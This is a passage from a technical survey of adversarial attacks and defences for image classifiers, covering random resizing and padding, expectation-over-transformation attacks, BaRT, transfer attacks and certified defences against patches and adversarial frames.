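Randomness alone does not explain the protection. Xie and colleagues also tried randomly changing brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, which was much less effective against the vanilla attack. With random brightness, Inception-v3's accuracy under FGSM at 2/255 was 34.9%, barely above the 33.2% without a defence. All four changes were part of the networks' normal training, so the networks had learned to give similar answers when brightness or colour varied.

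### What one pixel of padding shows

To study padding separately, Xie and colleagues used only four padding patterns. They enlarged 500 images to 330×330 and placed each in a corner of a 331×331 background, leaving one row and one column of zeros. The attacker prepared for three corners (top left, top right and bottom left). The defence always used the bottom right, so it involved no randomness.

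| Network | C&W, three attacked corners | C&W, fourth corner | FGSM 10/255, three attacked corners | FGSM 10/255, fourth corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.8% | 70.2% | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-v2-101 | 0.9% | 76.8% | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1.0% | 79.4% | 67.4% | 70.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 2.4% | 98.2% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

For Inception-v3 under C&W, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 70.2% when the image moved to the fourth corner. Xie and colleagues conclude that different padding patterns can effectively counter adversarial examples. But the increase shows only that these attack images are fragile, since the network is no more robust in that corner than in the others. With the image always at the bottom right, the network is an ordinary classifier without random parts, and an attacker who knew the position could attack it directly. The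 attack's success in the other three corners suggests that this would be easy.

DeepFool and C&W images are fragile partly because these attacks look for small changes, so the images may be only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can restore the correct answer. C&W has a setting that makes the wrong class lead by a wider margin, which should make its images sturdier but requires larger changes. Moving the FGSM images, whose perturbations were not minimised, hardly improved their classification.

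Downsampling probably contributes too, because shifting the image by one pixel changes which values the network keeps. A perturbation tuned to one alignment may lose its effect at another, as Karmon and colleagues' visible patch did.

Enlarging the image from 330 to 331 pixels, without padding, disrupted the attacks even more than padding did. Inception-v3's accuracy rose from 2.6% to 97.8% under C&W and from 2.6% to 99.4% under DeepFool. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels as well as moving them, which may explain the difference. But the attacker prepared for three patterns in the padding test and only one here, so the results are not directly comparable.

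### Second place in the NIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain ran a contest for attacks and defences at the machine-learning conference NIPS 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every defence against every attack on 5,000 new images. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, depending on the image. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

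Xie and colleagues entered the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 with a modified version of their defence. This version used sizes from 310 to 330, mirrored the image half the time and averaged the network's predictions over 30 random patterns.

| Defence | Rank among 107 | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry, a network that removes perturbations | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
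| Random resizing and padding with adversarial training | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Adversarial training alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Adding the random steps raised the score from 0.773 to 0.924, removing about two-thirds of the errors. This is good evidence that the steps help against attackers who do not know about them. The contest could not test the steps against informed attackers, because participants had no access to the defences and did not know that this one used random layers. Even so, at least one submitted attack caused errors on about three-quarters of the images.

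The contest entry was also slower, taking 126 seconds per 100 images compared with 17 for the adversarially trained network alone. Averaging over 30 patterns probably accounts for most of the difference.

### Averaging over the defence's random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that defeated the defence, was originally meant for physical objects. A perturbation that works on a digital image often fails when someone prints the image and photographs it from another angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) therefore optimised a perturbation for many viewing conditions at once. They used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that Inception-v3 classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. In a digital test with random rotation, scaling, shifts, brightness changes and noise, their images produced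 the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of cases on average.

The same idea applies to a defence that transforms its input at random. Let t be one random choice of size and position, and L(t(x′)) the loss when the classifier receives the transformed attack image. The attacker wants a high average loss over all the choices the defence could make. If the defence uses pattern i with probability pᵢ, this average is

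J(x′) = p₁L(t₁(x′)) + p₂L(t₂(x′)) + ... + p_N L(t_N(x′))

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the probabilities do not depend on the image, so

∇J(x′) = p₁∇L(t₁(x′)) + p₂∇L(t₂(x′)) + ... + p_N∇L(t_N(x′))

In other words, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[L(t(x′))] = E[∇L(t(x′))]

Here E means the average over the defence's random choices. An attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing m random patterns, computing an ordinary gradient for each and averaging the results.

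The attacker has to pass each gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels, which is easy for both operations. For the padding, the attacker discards the gradients for the added zeros, since those cells do not depend on the image. For the resizing, each resized pixel is a weighted sum of original pixels, so the attacker passes its gradient to those pixels in proportion to their weights.

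A tiny classifier shows why averaging helps. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with value 0.5, and the defence places it at random in a row of four cells, filling the rest with zeros. The classifier multiplies the four cells by 3, −1, 2 and 1, adds the results and subtracts 0.4 to get a score. Its answer is correct if the score is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.4 to lower the score.

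| Position | Gradient of the score for the two pixels | Original score | Score after attacking the left position only | Score after attacking the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3, −1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Middle | −1, 2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Right | 2, 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

An attacker who considers only the left position lowers the first pixel to 0.1 and raises the second to 0.9. This fools the classifier in that position, but the classifier is still correct in the other two, and its score in the middle rises. The single-pattern attack on the real defence failed in the same way.

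The average gradient is (3 − 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33 for the first pixel and (−1 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 for the second. Both are positive, so the attacker lowers both pixels to 0.1. The classifier is then wrong in all three positions, so changing the position no longer defeats the attack. The scores on the left are less far below zero than in the single-position attack.

### From 32.8% to 0.0%

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to random resizing and padding. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that had no mathematical guarantee but whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence makes gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the exploitable errors. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

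In their test, the attacker knew the network's weights and the range of sizes and positions, but not the random choice that the defence would make. They used Inception-v3 and 1,000 random ImageNet images, and chose a random target class for each. No pixel value could change by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random sizes and positions.
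2. Apply each one to the current attack image and compute the gradient with respect to the original pixels.
3. Average the gradients and change the image slightly in the direction that favours the target class.
4. Reduce any pixel change that exceeds the limit.

The next step starts with new random draws. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% and produced the target class for every image. Xie and colleagues' own attacks had left accuracy at 32.8%.

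An attack on an image counted as successful only if the defended network misclassified the image in all ten random draws. If the network still recognised an image in a fifth of its draws, it would have only an 11% chance of making ten errors in a row, so a few such images could pass the test by luck, but not a thousand.

Xie and colleagues' lowest accuracy for Inception-v3 was 32.8%, under the ensemble-pattern FGSM attack at 10/255, compared with 62.9% under C&W. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used different images, but their result is more impressive because they allowed smaller changes and targeted a specific wrong class, which is harder.

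The high accuracy under C&W had been a warning sign. However much the attacker knew, the defended network did better against the many-step attacks than against FGSM. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this pattern as a symptom of obfuscated gradients, because an attack that takes many small steps should find errors at least as well as one that takes a single large step under the same limit on the size of the change. The pattern is not conclusive here, since FGSM made a change of fixed size while DeepFool and C&W looked for small changes.

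An error in reproducing the defence is unlikely to explain the 0.0%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say in their conference slides that they first reproduced the original results with the original attacks and then showed the designers their findings.

They reported the 0.0% accuracy under EOT only for the random steps with an ordinary Inception-v3. They did not report a test of the contest entry, which combined the defence with adversarial training. In the slides, they answer "Not usually" to the question of whether they had tried such combinations. Adversarial training probably would not have protected the combined defence, since the adversarially trained network alone had an accuracy of only 1.9% against the most damaging contest attack.

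### Why the full attack was possible

Xie and colleagues had considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns but called it "computationally impossible" because making so many patterns fail at once would take an extremely long time and might never converge. Their estimate assumed that the attacker had to compute a gradient for every pattern at each step, or about 12.5 million gradients per image over 1,000 steps.

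*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2018 attack sampled 30 random patterns at each of 1,000 steps, which required 30,000 gradients. That is about 1/418 of the number needed to try every pattern at each step.

If the gradients have a standard deviation of σ across patterns, an estimate that averages m independent draws has a typical error of σ/√m. For 30 draws, this is about 0.18σ, whether the defence has 12,528 patterns or 12 million. These errors differ from step to step, so they partly cancel out over a long attack.

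The ensemble-pattern attack had already used 21 patterns at a time, not many fewer than 30, but it used the same 21 at every step, so the perturbation could exploit details specific to them. When the patterns are new at every step, a change to the image lasts only if it helps on most of them. Zając and colleagues' adversarial frames worked on new pictures for the same reason.

The attacker does not need to sample every pattern. With 30,000 draws, any particular placement at size 299 has about a 42% chance of never coming up. The perturbation still worked on the defence's own random draws, so success on some patterns must have carried over to others that the attack had not used. Gao and colleagues later repeated the attack with only one random pattern per step. It succeeded on every image after 200 steps, which could cover at most 1.6% of the patterns.

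The concern about convergence was more reasonable. Averaging gradients can't help if no small perturbation works on most patterns, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. But for this defence, the attack converged with perturbations within the usual limit of about 8/255.

The network would not have been more robust if the attack had been slower, because the attack would still have found the same errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence should not depend on an artificial limit on the attacker's computing power.

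Time limits can make averaging gradients over random transformations look less effective than it is. Sangxia Huang's team also used this method in the NIPS contest. Its untargeted attack came second and caused errors on at least 34% of the images against every defence used in the scoring. But Huang found that random transformations severely reduced the success of targeted attacks, even with white-box access, and left them out of the targeted entry. Contest attacks had to process 100 images in 500 seconds, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used as many steps as each attack needed, between 100 and 10,000.

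Researchers still use random resizing and padding to test black-box attacks whose images are prepared on a different network. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), two older attacks prepared on Inception-v3 succeeded against this defence only 8.0% and 12.0% of the time. Their average success over seven defences was also low, at 13.0% and 17.0%, so much of the difficulty probably comes from the change of network. The attack with the 8.0% rate uses random resizing and padding to vary the image at each step, an idea from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). EOT remains a standard adaptive attack on newer random defences, as in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

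## Why random transformations protect less than their number suggests

After expectation over transformation (EOT) defeated random resizing and padding in 2018, some researchers tried to strengthen random defences by adding many more transformations. But a network has to classify ordinary images correctly under all of these transformations, and the better it does this, the less the transformations disrupt an attack.

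### Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues introduced Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies randomly chosen transformations to each image, in random order and at random strengths, before classifying it. The transformations belong to ten groups and include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). Choosing k transformations from n gives n!/(n − k)! ordered sequences, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Choosing five from 25 gives 6,375,600 sequences, without counting variations in strength, compared with 12,528 patterns for random resizing and padding.

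Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Their strongest attack used expectation over transformation (EOT). Because some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, they also trained a small network to approximate each transformation and used that network's gradient, a method called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

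Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these imitations made the attack much weaker. They rebuilt BaRT because its code and weights were not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255. The table shows accuracy with nearly all of BaRT's transformations and with only those that have usable gradients.

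| Gradients used by the attack | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| BPDA | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Ignore the transformations | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, BPDA elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

With the defence unchanged, exact gradients cut the fuller version's accuracy from 52.32% to 25.24%. Even ignoring the transformations when computing gradients worked better than imitating them. One reason is that each output pixel of the imitation network depends only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, whereas a random crop of a 224×224 image can move pixels much further. The imitation networks also learned from unaltered images, but during an attack they receive images that earlier transformations have changed.

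### A stronger attack on a stronger defence

Sitawarin and colleagues then built their own version of the defence to give random transformations the best chance of working. They used 33 types of differentiable transformation and searched automatically for the most robust settings. The defence averages the network's predicted probabilities over several transformed copies of the image.

They also improved the attack in three ways:

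- Unlike standard EOT, it averages the class scores over the random draws instead of the losses. It then maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, which makes the gradients less noisy.
- It gives more weight to gradients that pass through a ResNet's skip connections, which carry a block's input past its convolutions.
- It combines several running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory length.

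| Attack | CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | Imagenette, up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Standard EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, the defence looked about 11 times as robust under standard EOT as under the new attack. Accuracy under the new attack levelled off only after more than 1,000 steps.

One reason AutoAttack did poorly is that it usually stops at the first error, and an image misclassified under one random draw may be classified correctly under the next. But this explains only a small part of the difference, because accuracy was still 77.34% even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted as an error every image that AutoAttack had caused the network to misclassify at least once.

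Adversarial training without random transformations did better than the tuned defence. Two networks trained this way kept 37.10% and 33.19% accuracy on Imagenette, and 45.30% and 46.89% on CIFAR-10. Combining random transformations with adversarial training gave only 8.68% on Imagenette and 41.30% on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the attack used in training had just 50 steps and was too weak for the network to learn much from it.

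*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT more favourably, as one of the few defences to withstand attacks designed for it, with 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This may be the 29.91% in the table, which is for the tuned defence rather than BaRT itself. In either case, the figure is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

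### Why tolerance removes protection

Gao and colleagues offer a more general explanation for these failures. They first found that attacks on many random defences do not need to average over several random draws at each step. One defence classifies 30 random crops of an image and takes a vote. An attack that averaged gradients over 30 crops per step succeeded on every image, and Gao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 99.0% with one crop per step and a smaller step size. Each step uses a new crop, so the attack still averages over crops over many steps.

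Averaging gradients over several draws within each step did help against strong random noise. With the same total number of gradients, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws in each of 100 steps and 34.8% of the time with one draw in each of 1,000 steps. Protection therefore depends on how differently the network responds to the transformations, not on how many there are.

Their main argument can be set out as follows:

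1. A useful defence must classify ordinary images correctly after transforming them.
2. To achieve this, designers train the network on transformed images and often take a vote over many random draws. Both make its answers less dependent on the transformation.
3. If the answer does not depend on the transformation at all, so that the network is invariant to it, the defended network gives every image, including an attacked one, the same answer as it would without the transformation.
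4. An attack on the network without transformations therefore also works on the defended network.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the loss of protection with a classifier whose inputs are single numbers. The two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier assigns each input to a class by its sign. An attacker can move the input by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 to the input.

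| Classifier | Correct before attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The first two columns of figures follow Gao and colleagues, who define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack. By this measure, the random shift seems to help until the classifier learns to tolerate it. The last column, the product of the other two, shows that the defence never increased the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack. The apparent gain came entirely from leaving out inputs that were misclassified before the attack.

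The general argument assumes more than the need for clean accuracy, because a network can be invariant to the transformations on ordinary photographs but not on attacked ones. Inception-v3, for example, recognised most photographs after random resizing and padding, but the same transformations disrupted adversarial images from the Carlini–Wagner attack that were made without regard to the defence. Gao and colleagues accept that a defence could work if its randomness affected only attacked images. But for every image in the 2018 test, EOT found a perturbation that survived the transformations.

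Their mathematical proof is also narrower than the argument, because it covers only the one-number example, in which the classifier can adapt only by moving its threshold and then taking a vote. The argument does not rule out that training on transformed images makes the network itself more robust. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, can even provide certified robustness.

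Experiments on photographs support the trade-off. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images before and after retraining a ResNet-34 to recognise the transformed images. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. They did not test all 25 transformations because of the computation needed for training.

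### Random resizing and padding as an attack

Attackers can also use random resizing and padding to fool networks they have no access to. In a transfer attack, they prepare an image on a network they have, called the surrogate, and use it against another. Many such images fail because they fit the surrogate too closely. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, whose first author also led the work on the original defence, reduces this problem by transforming the image during the attack:

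1. Start with a 299×299 image and a surrogate network.
2. With a probability of 0.5, resize the current image to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels and place it at a random position on a 330×330 background of zeros. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.
3. Compute the gradient and change each pixel value of the attack image by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Limit the total change to 15/255 and repeat for about 19 steps.

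Each step uses at most one random transformation, so this diverse-input attack does not average over several draws as EOT usually does. Resizing and padding gave the best transfer of the transformations tested, which included rotation and flipping. The table shows success rates for images prepared on Inception-v3. The momentum versions carry over part of each earlier gradient to keep the direction steady.

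| Attack | Inception-v4 | 152-layer ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Diverse inputs | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Momentum | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| Momentum and diverse inputs | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Diverse inputs improved transfer in every case, but the adversarially trained network remained difficult to fool.

The researchers also attacked the random resizing and padding entry from the NIPS 2017 contest, this time with images prepared on eight networks at once. One of the eight was the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, the kind of network the entry used, so the test was not purely black-box.

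| Attack | Adversarially trained network alone | Contest entry with random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 95.4% | 45.7% |
| Momentum and diverse inputs | 92.4% | 69.8% |

Diverse inputs reduced the benefit of the entry's random steps from about 50 points to 23, even though the attack did not copy the entry's exact procedure.

Diverse inputs can also weaken an attack. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, compared two surrogates on ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained network. Diverse inputs raised the standard surrogate's average success rate against four target networks from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the adversarially trained surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing shifts both networks' gradients away from the best direction, and that only the standard network's noisy gradients benefit from the variety. The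 effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100.

Many transfer attacks now use diverse inputs by default. Jiang and Chen warn that this default can make a defence look more robust than it is if the tester generates the attack images on an adversarially trained network.

### Where randomness still helps

Random transformations can stop attackers who don't account for them, as the contest showed. They also make black-box attacks harder, because random changes in the model's scores hide the effect of each small change to the image. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) consider this a real benefit when the attacker can make few queries, but they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attacks.

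An attacker with more queries can submit the same image several times and average the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* tested this with Square Attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging ten queries at each of 1,000 steps, for a total of 10,000 queries. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random factor, especially when the range of factors was wider.

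Averaging cannot remove a distortion that is the same every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this to explain why its defence did better than random logit scaling against informed attackers, though it acknowledges that the evidence does not prove this explanation.

Randomness can also help an attacker who needs only one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a random defence classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so N times in a row is p^N. At p = 0.95, this is about 60% for ten attempts and 8% for 50. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a random filter could keep uploading the same file until it got through, whereas a filter that makes the same choices every time would give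 the same answer to each upload.

### What a fair test requires

Researchers testing a defence should state what the attacker knows, how much the image may change and what counts as success. In white-box tests, attackers usually know everything except the next random draw, as they did in 2018. Success could mean a single error in many attempts or a high average error rate, and these two measures can give very different results for the same images.

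The attack must also use exact gradients where they exist, and enough random draws and steps that adding more no longer lowers the classifier's accuracy. The tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues would have seemed robust if the attack had used too few steps or a poorly chosen loss.

After the attack, the tester should classify each finished image many times. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) studied purification defences, which use a generative model to remove perturbations. It found that results based on one classification per image could be highly unstable, even when the attack averaged over 20 draws per step, and it recommends a separate check with 50 draws. When it rechecked images from an earlier attack, robust accuracy was substantially higher than first reported, so a poor test can also make a defence look too weak.

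Fixing a defence's random choices helps to separate the effect of randomness from the rest of the defence. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% in the original random version, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two used in turn. Three used in turn did as well as the original. Most of the measured robustness therefore did not depend on randomness, and a few noise patterns were enough to provide the rest.

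Some of that remaining robustness may exist only because random defences are hard to test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that EOT resembles a transfer attack when the defence is highly random, because the attacker optimises for the average of many draws but the attack is tested on a different, single draw. Even an attack that averages over many draws can therefore miss errors that an attack on one known draw would find.

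### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests with informed attackers mostly confirm that random transformations are weak defences. In *DRIFT* (2025), the accuracy of BaRT and JPEG compression fell close to zero on every convolutional network and vision transformer tested. The paper reports about 60% accuracy for its own defence on a ResNet-v2 under attacks that combine BPDA and EOT. That figure may be too high, because BPDA greatly overstated robustness in the BaRT re-evaluation.

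Similar defences for vision-language models such as CLIP combine the model's answers to several randomly altered views of a picture. *T-VSS* (2026) tested its own defence and others of this kind with an EOT attack that accounted for the random views and the defence's adjustments. With CLIP ViT-B/16, every defence had a robust accuracy below 8%. *ATAC* (2025) also used EOT to test its defence for CLIP, and assumed an attacker who knew the random alterations and the threshold at which the defence starts to correct an image.

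Some designers now limit their claims accordingly. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) claims protection only against black-box transfer attacks and describes defending against informed attackers as an open challenge.

Some papers still report high white-box robustness for random defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a new one keeps 76.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255, compared with 86.81% on clean images. The attack used 100 steps, five random draws per step and five restarts. The paper also tested the defence with Square Attack, transfer attacks and AutoAttack's mode for random defences. That mode had left an earlier Imagenette defence with 83.83% accuracy, which Sitawarin and colleagues later reduced to 6.34% with a longer, better-designed attack. The new defence needs a similarly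 demanding test.

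## Cropping or masking the border

Cropping can remove the attacker's pixels, whereas random transformations leave them in the picture. It is a particularly suitable defense against frames, because a frame is always at the edge and the defender knows where to cut. Many classifiers already crop their inputs during ordinary preprocessing.

### What a centre crop removes

A common procedure for ImageNet classifiers resizes a photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224×224 pixels. This removes 16 pixels from each side of a square photograph, or 23% of its area.

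Suppose a 500×500 image has an adversarial frame in its outermost pixels. Resizing the image to 256×256 multiplies every length by 0.512, and the crop then removes 16 pixels from each side.

| Frame width in the upload | Width after resizing | Width after the crop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 10.2 | 0 |
| 30 pixels | 15.4 | 0 |
| 40 pixels | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 pixels | 25.6 | 9.6 |

A frame must be wider than about 31 pixels to reach the classifier, although a slightly narrower one could leave a faint trace because resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If the software skipped the crop and resized the picture straight to 224×224, a 10-pixel frame would leave 4.5 pixels at the input. With the crop, the attacker needs a 40-pixel frame to leave the same 4.5 pixels, and that frame covers 29% of the upload instead of 8%.

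This obstacle did not affect the published frame attacks. Zając and colleagues added their frames to photographs that were already 224×224 pixels, and Croce and colleagues also attacked images of that size.

Only the innermost 9 pixels of the 40-pixel frame reach the classifier after the crop, so the outer 31 can be any colour. An attacker who knows this could make the outer pixels plain white and optimise only the thin coloured line next to the picture. Because the crop is the same every time, the attacker can include it when computing gradients, without averaging over random crops.

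The protection also depends on the software's settings. If the software resized the shorter side to 232 pixels before keeping the central 224, it would remove only four pixels per side, and a frame wider than about 9 pixels on the same upload would not be fully removed.

On a rectangular photograph, the crop removes much more from the longer dimension. A 640×480 picture shrinks to about 341×256, so the crop removes 30 original pixels from the top and bottom but 110 from each side. A 40-pixel frame around the original would lose its left and right sides completely, leaving strips at the top and bottom that are each about five pixels high after resizing.

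The crop also discards real content. In this example, it removes 43% of the photograph. In the 500×500 picture, an object 40 pixels wide at the left edge would shrink to 20.5 pixels, and the crop would leave only 4.5 of them. This may matter little for a classifier whose subjects are usually in the centre, but a traffic-light detector has to find small objects anywhere in the scene. In images of skin lesions, cropping away dark corners can also remove part of a large lesion.

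### Letting small views vote

Certified patch defences aim to prove that no patch of a given size can change the classifier's prediction for a particular image. Most assume that the attacker controls one square, which can be anywhere in the image and contain any pixel values. A frame can have fewer pixels than such a square, but it extends around the whole image, so the proof may not apply to it.

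Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limit a patch's influence by classifying many small views of the image separately:

1. Keep one small square block or one narrow column of the image, and replace everything else with a special value that no real pixel has.
2. Classify this view. The network may vote for one class or several, or abstain if it finds too little evidence.
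3. Repeat for every possible position of the block or column.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

Earlier smoothing methods sampled views at random, but this method uses every view, so its result is deterministic. On CIFAR-10, column voting takes 32 classifications per image, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for a randomized version.

A patch can affect only the views that overlap it. If the patch is m pixels wide and the column is s pixels wide, there are m + s − 1 such views, or (m + s − 1)² for square blocks. In each one, the attacker might take a vote from the leading class and give it to a rival. The patch therefore cannot change the prediction if the leading class is ahead by more than twice the number of affected views.

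For a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 and columns four pixels wide, 8 of the 32 views overlap the patch, so a lead of more than 16 votes is enough to certify a prediction. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of test images in this setting, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, with 42×42 patches and columns 25 pixels wide, they certified 13.9%, with 44.6% accuracy on clean images.

Neither column voting nor row voting can certify any prediction against a frame, because every column and every row contains part of the frame at both ends. On a 224-pixel-wide image, the attacker could affect all 224 column views, so the leading class would need to be ahead by more than 448 votes, but it can receive at most 224.

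Blocks do better, because some of them lie entirely inside the frame. Levine and Feizi did not test blocks on ImageNet, so the figures here are for a hypothetical case with 50×50 blocks, a 224×224 image and a three-pixel frame. Their method uses 224 × 224 = 50,176 block positions. The picture inside the frame is 218 pixels wide, so (218 − 50 + 1)² = 28,561 blocks avoid the frame, and the other 21,615 touch it. That is 43% of the views, so the leading class would need a lead of about 86% of the votes, which means winning about 93% of them if every view casts exactly one vote.

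Most of these affected views occur because a block that extends past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge, much as circular padding joins opposite sides of an image. About 39% of the blocks wrap around like this, and all of them contain edge pixels.

| Blocks used | Number of views | Views touching the frame | Lead needed against the frame | Lead needed against a central 32×32 patch |
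|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with wrapping | 50,176 | 43.1% | 86.2% | 26.2% |
| Only those that fit inside the image | 30,625 | 6.7% | 13.5% | 42.8% |

Without wrapping, block voting could plausibly certify many images against a thin frame, but it would be weaker against patches in the centre, which affect a larger share of the remaining views. This estimate is based only on counts of views, and an experiment would be needed to show whether a network could reach the required vote leads from 50×50 blocks.

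*Filtered-ViT* similarly criticises this kind of guarantee because the assumptions about a patch's size and position may fail in medical images, where artefacts can be irregular or spread over several regions.

### Masking the picture twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides one part of the picture at a time, instead of showing the network a small part of it. The defence works with any image classifier. For a 32×32 patch, which covers about 2% of a 224×224 image, it uses 36 overlapping square masks, each 64 pixels wide by the paper's formula. At least one of the masks completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

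1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked images.
2. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each masked image whose prediction differs from the majority. Add every mask to it as a second mask and classify the results.
4. If all these predictions agree with that image's own prediction, return its label.
5. If no image passes this test, return the majority label from step 1.

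The guarantee has two conditions: at least one mask must cover the whole attacked area, and the network must classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Together they rule out a wrong answer at each point where the procedure can end:

- The first predictions cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and gives the correct one.
- A wrong label cannot pass the test in step 4, because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces a disagreement.
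- If the majority is wrong, the image whose mask hides the patch has a minority label. All its two-mask predictions are correct, so it passes the test and the procedure never reaches step 5.

Certifying an image requires 666 predictions, 36 with one mask and 630 with two different masks. With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network.

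A frame violates the first condition. A three-pixel frame has 2,652 pixels, and a 64×64 mask hides at most 375 of them, when it is in a corner. So at least about 86% of the frame remains visible in every one-masked image. All 36 predictions could be the same wrong label, which the defence would return in step 2. The proof therefore no longer rules out a successful attack, although some frames may still fail.

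Xiang and colleagues also extended the defence to other shapes. For an attacker who can use any rectangle covering at most 1% of the image, including a strip one or two pixels wide along a whole side, they combined masks for six shapes that together cover all such rectangles. They certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a 1% square. Against two 1% squares, the figure was 45.8%. Neither result applies to a complete frame, because it has four connected strips.

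### A mask shaped like the frame

The proof does not require square masks. If the attacker can change only the outermost three pixels, one mask that blanks those pixels covers the whole attacked area. The double-masking procedure then doesn't need to search for the attack and reduces to classifying the picture once with its border blanked. Changes to the border cannot affect the answer, so certified accuracy is the network's accuracy on pictures masked in this way. Cropping gives the same guarantee for the pixels it removes.

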